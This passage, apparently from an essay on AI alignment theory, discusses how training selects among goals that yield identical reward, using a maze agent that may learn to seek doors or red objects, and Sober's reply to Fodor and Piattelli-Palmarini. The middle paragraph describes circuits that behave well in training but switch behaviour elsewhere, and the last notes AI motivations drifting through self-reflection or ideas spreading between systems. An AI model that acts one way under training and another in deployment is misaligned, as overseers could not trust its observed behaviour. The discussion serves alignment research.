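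The escape is possible, but it weakens the premise that goals help circuits survive. In the earlier example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red objects earn the same reward, so the reward cannot explain why the agent learned one goal and not the other. Sober discusses a similar problem in biology. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection cannot distinguish between two traits that always occur together. Sober replies that one trait may still cause the success while the other only accompanies it, and that an experiment can separate them. Putting a red object far from the door would show which goal the agent had learned, but not that training favored it, since the other goal would have earned the same reward.

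If several goals produce the same behaviour in training, other factors determine which one the model learns, such as what it learned in pretraining, which circuit formed first, how many weights each circuit needs, and weight decay. A circuit that behaves well in training but switches to another behaviour elsewhere may need a detector and a response that it never uses in training, and weight decay shrinks these over a long run unless ordinary tasks use the same weights. A circuit that seeks red things has no such unused parts, because the computation that takes the agent to red doors in training also takes it to other red things later. Training therefore maintains the unwanted behaviour together with the useful one.

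The escape also lasts only as long as the training data don't expose the difference. If developers add mazes with blue doors, seeking red things reduces reward, and gradient updates correct it like any other mistake. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that the motivations of AI systems will keep changing during use, especially if the systems gain better memory and can keep learning. It also names two influences that its model leaves out: a system's reflection on its own aims, which it says might be the main cause of AI motivations, and ideas that spread between systems as culture spreads between people. Either could change what a system pursues without updating its weights.
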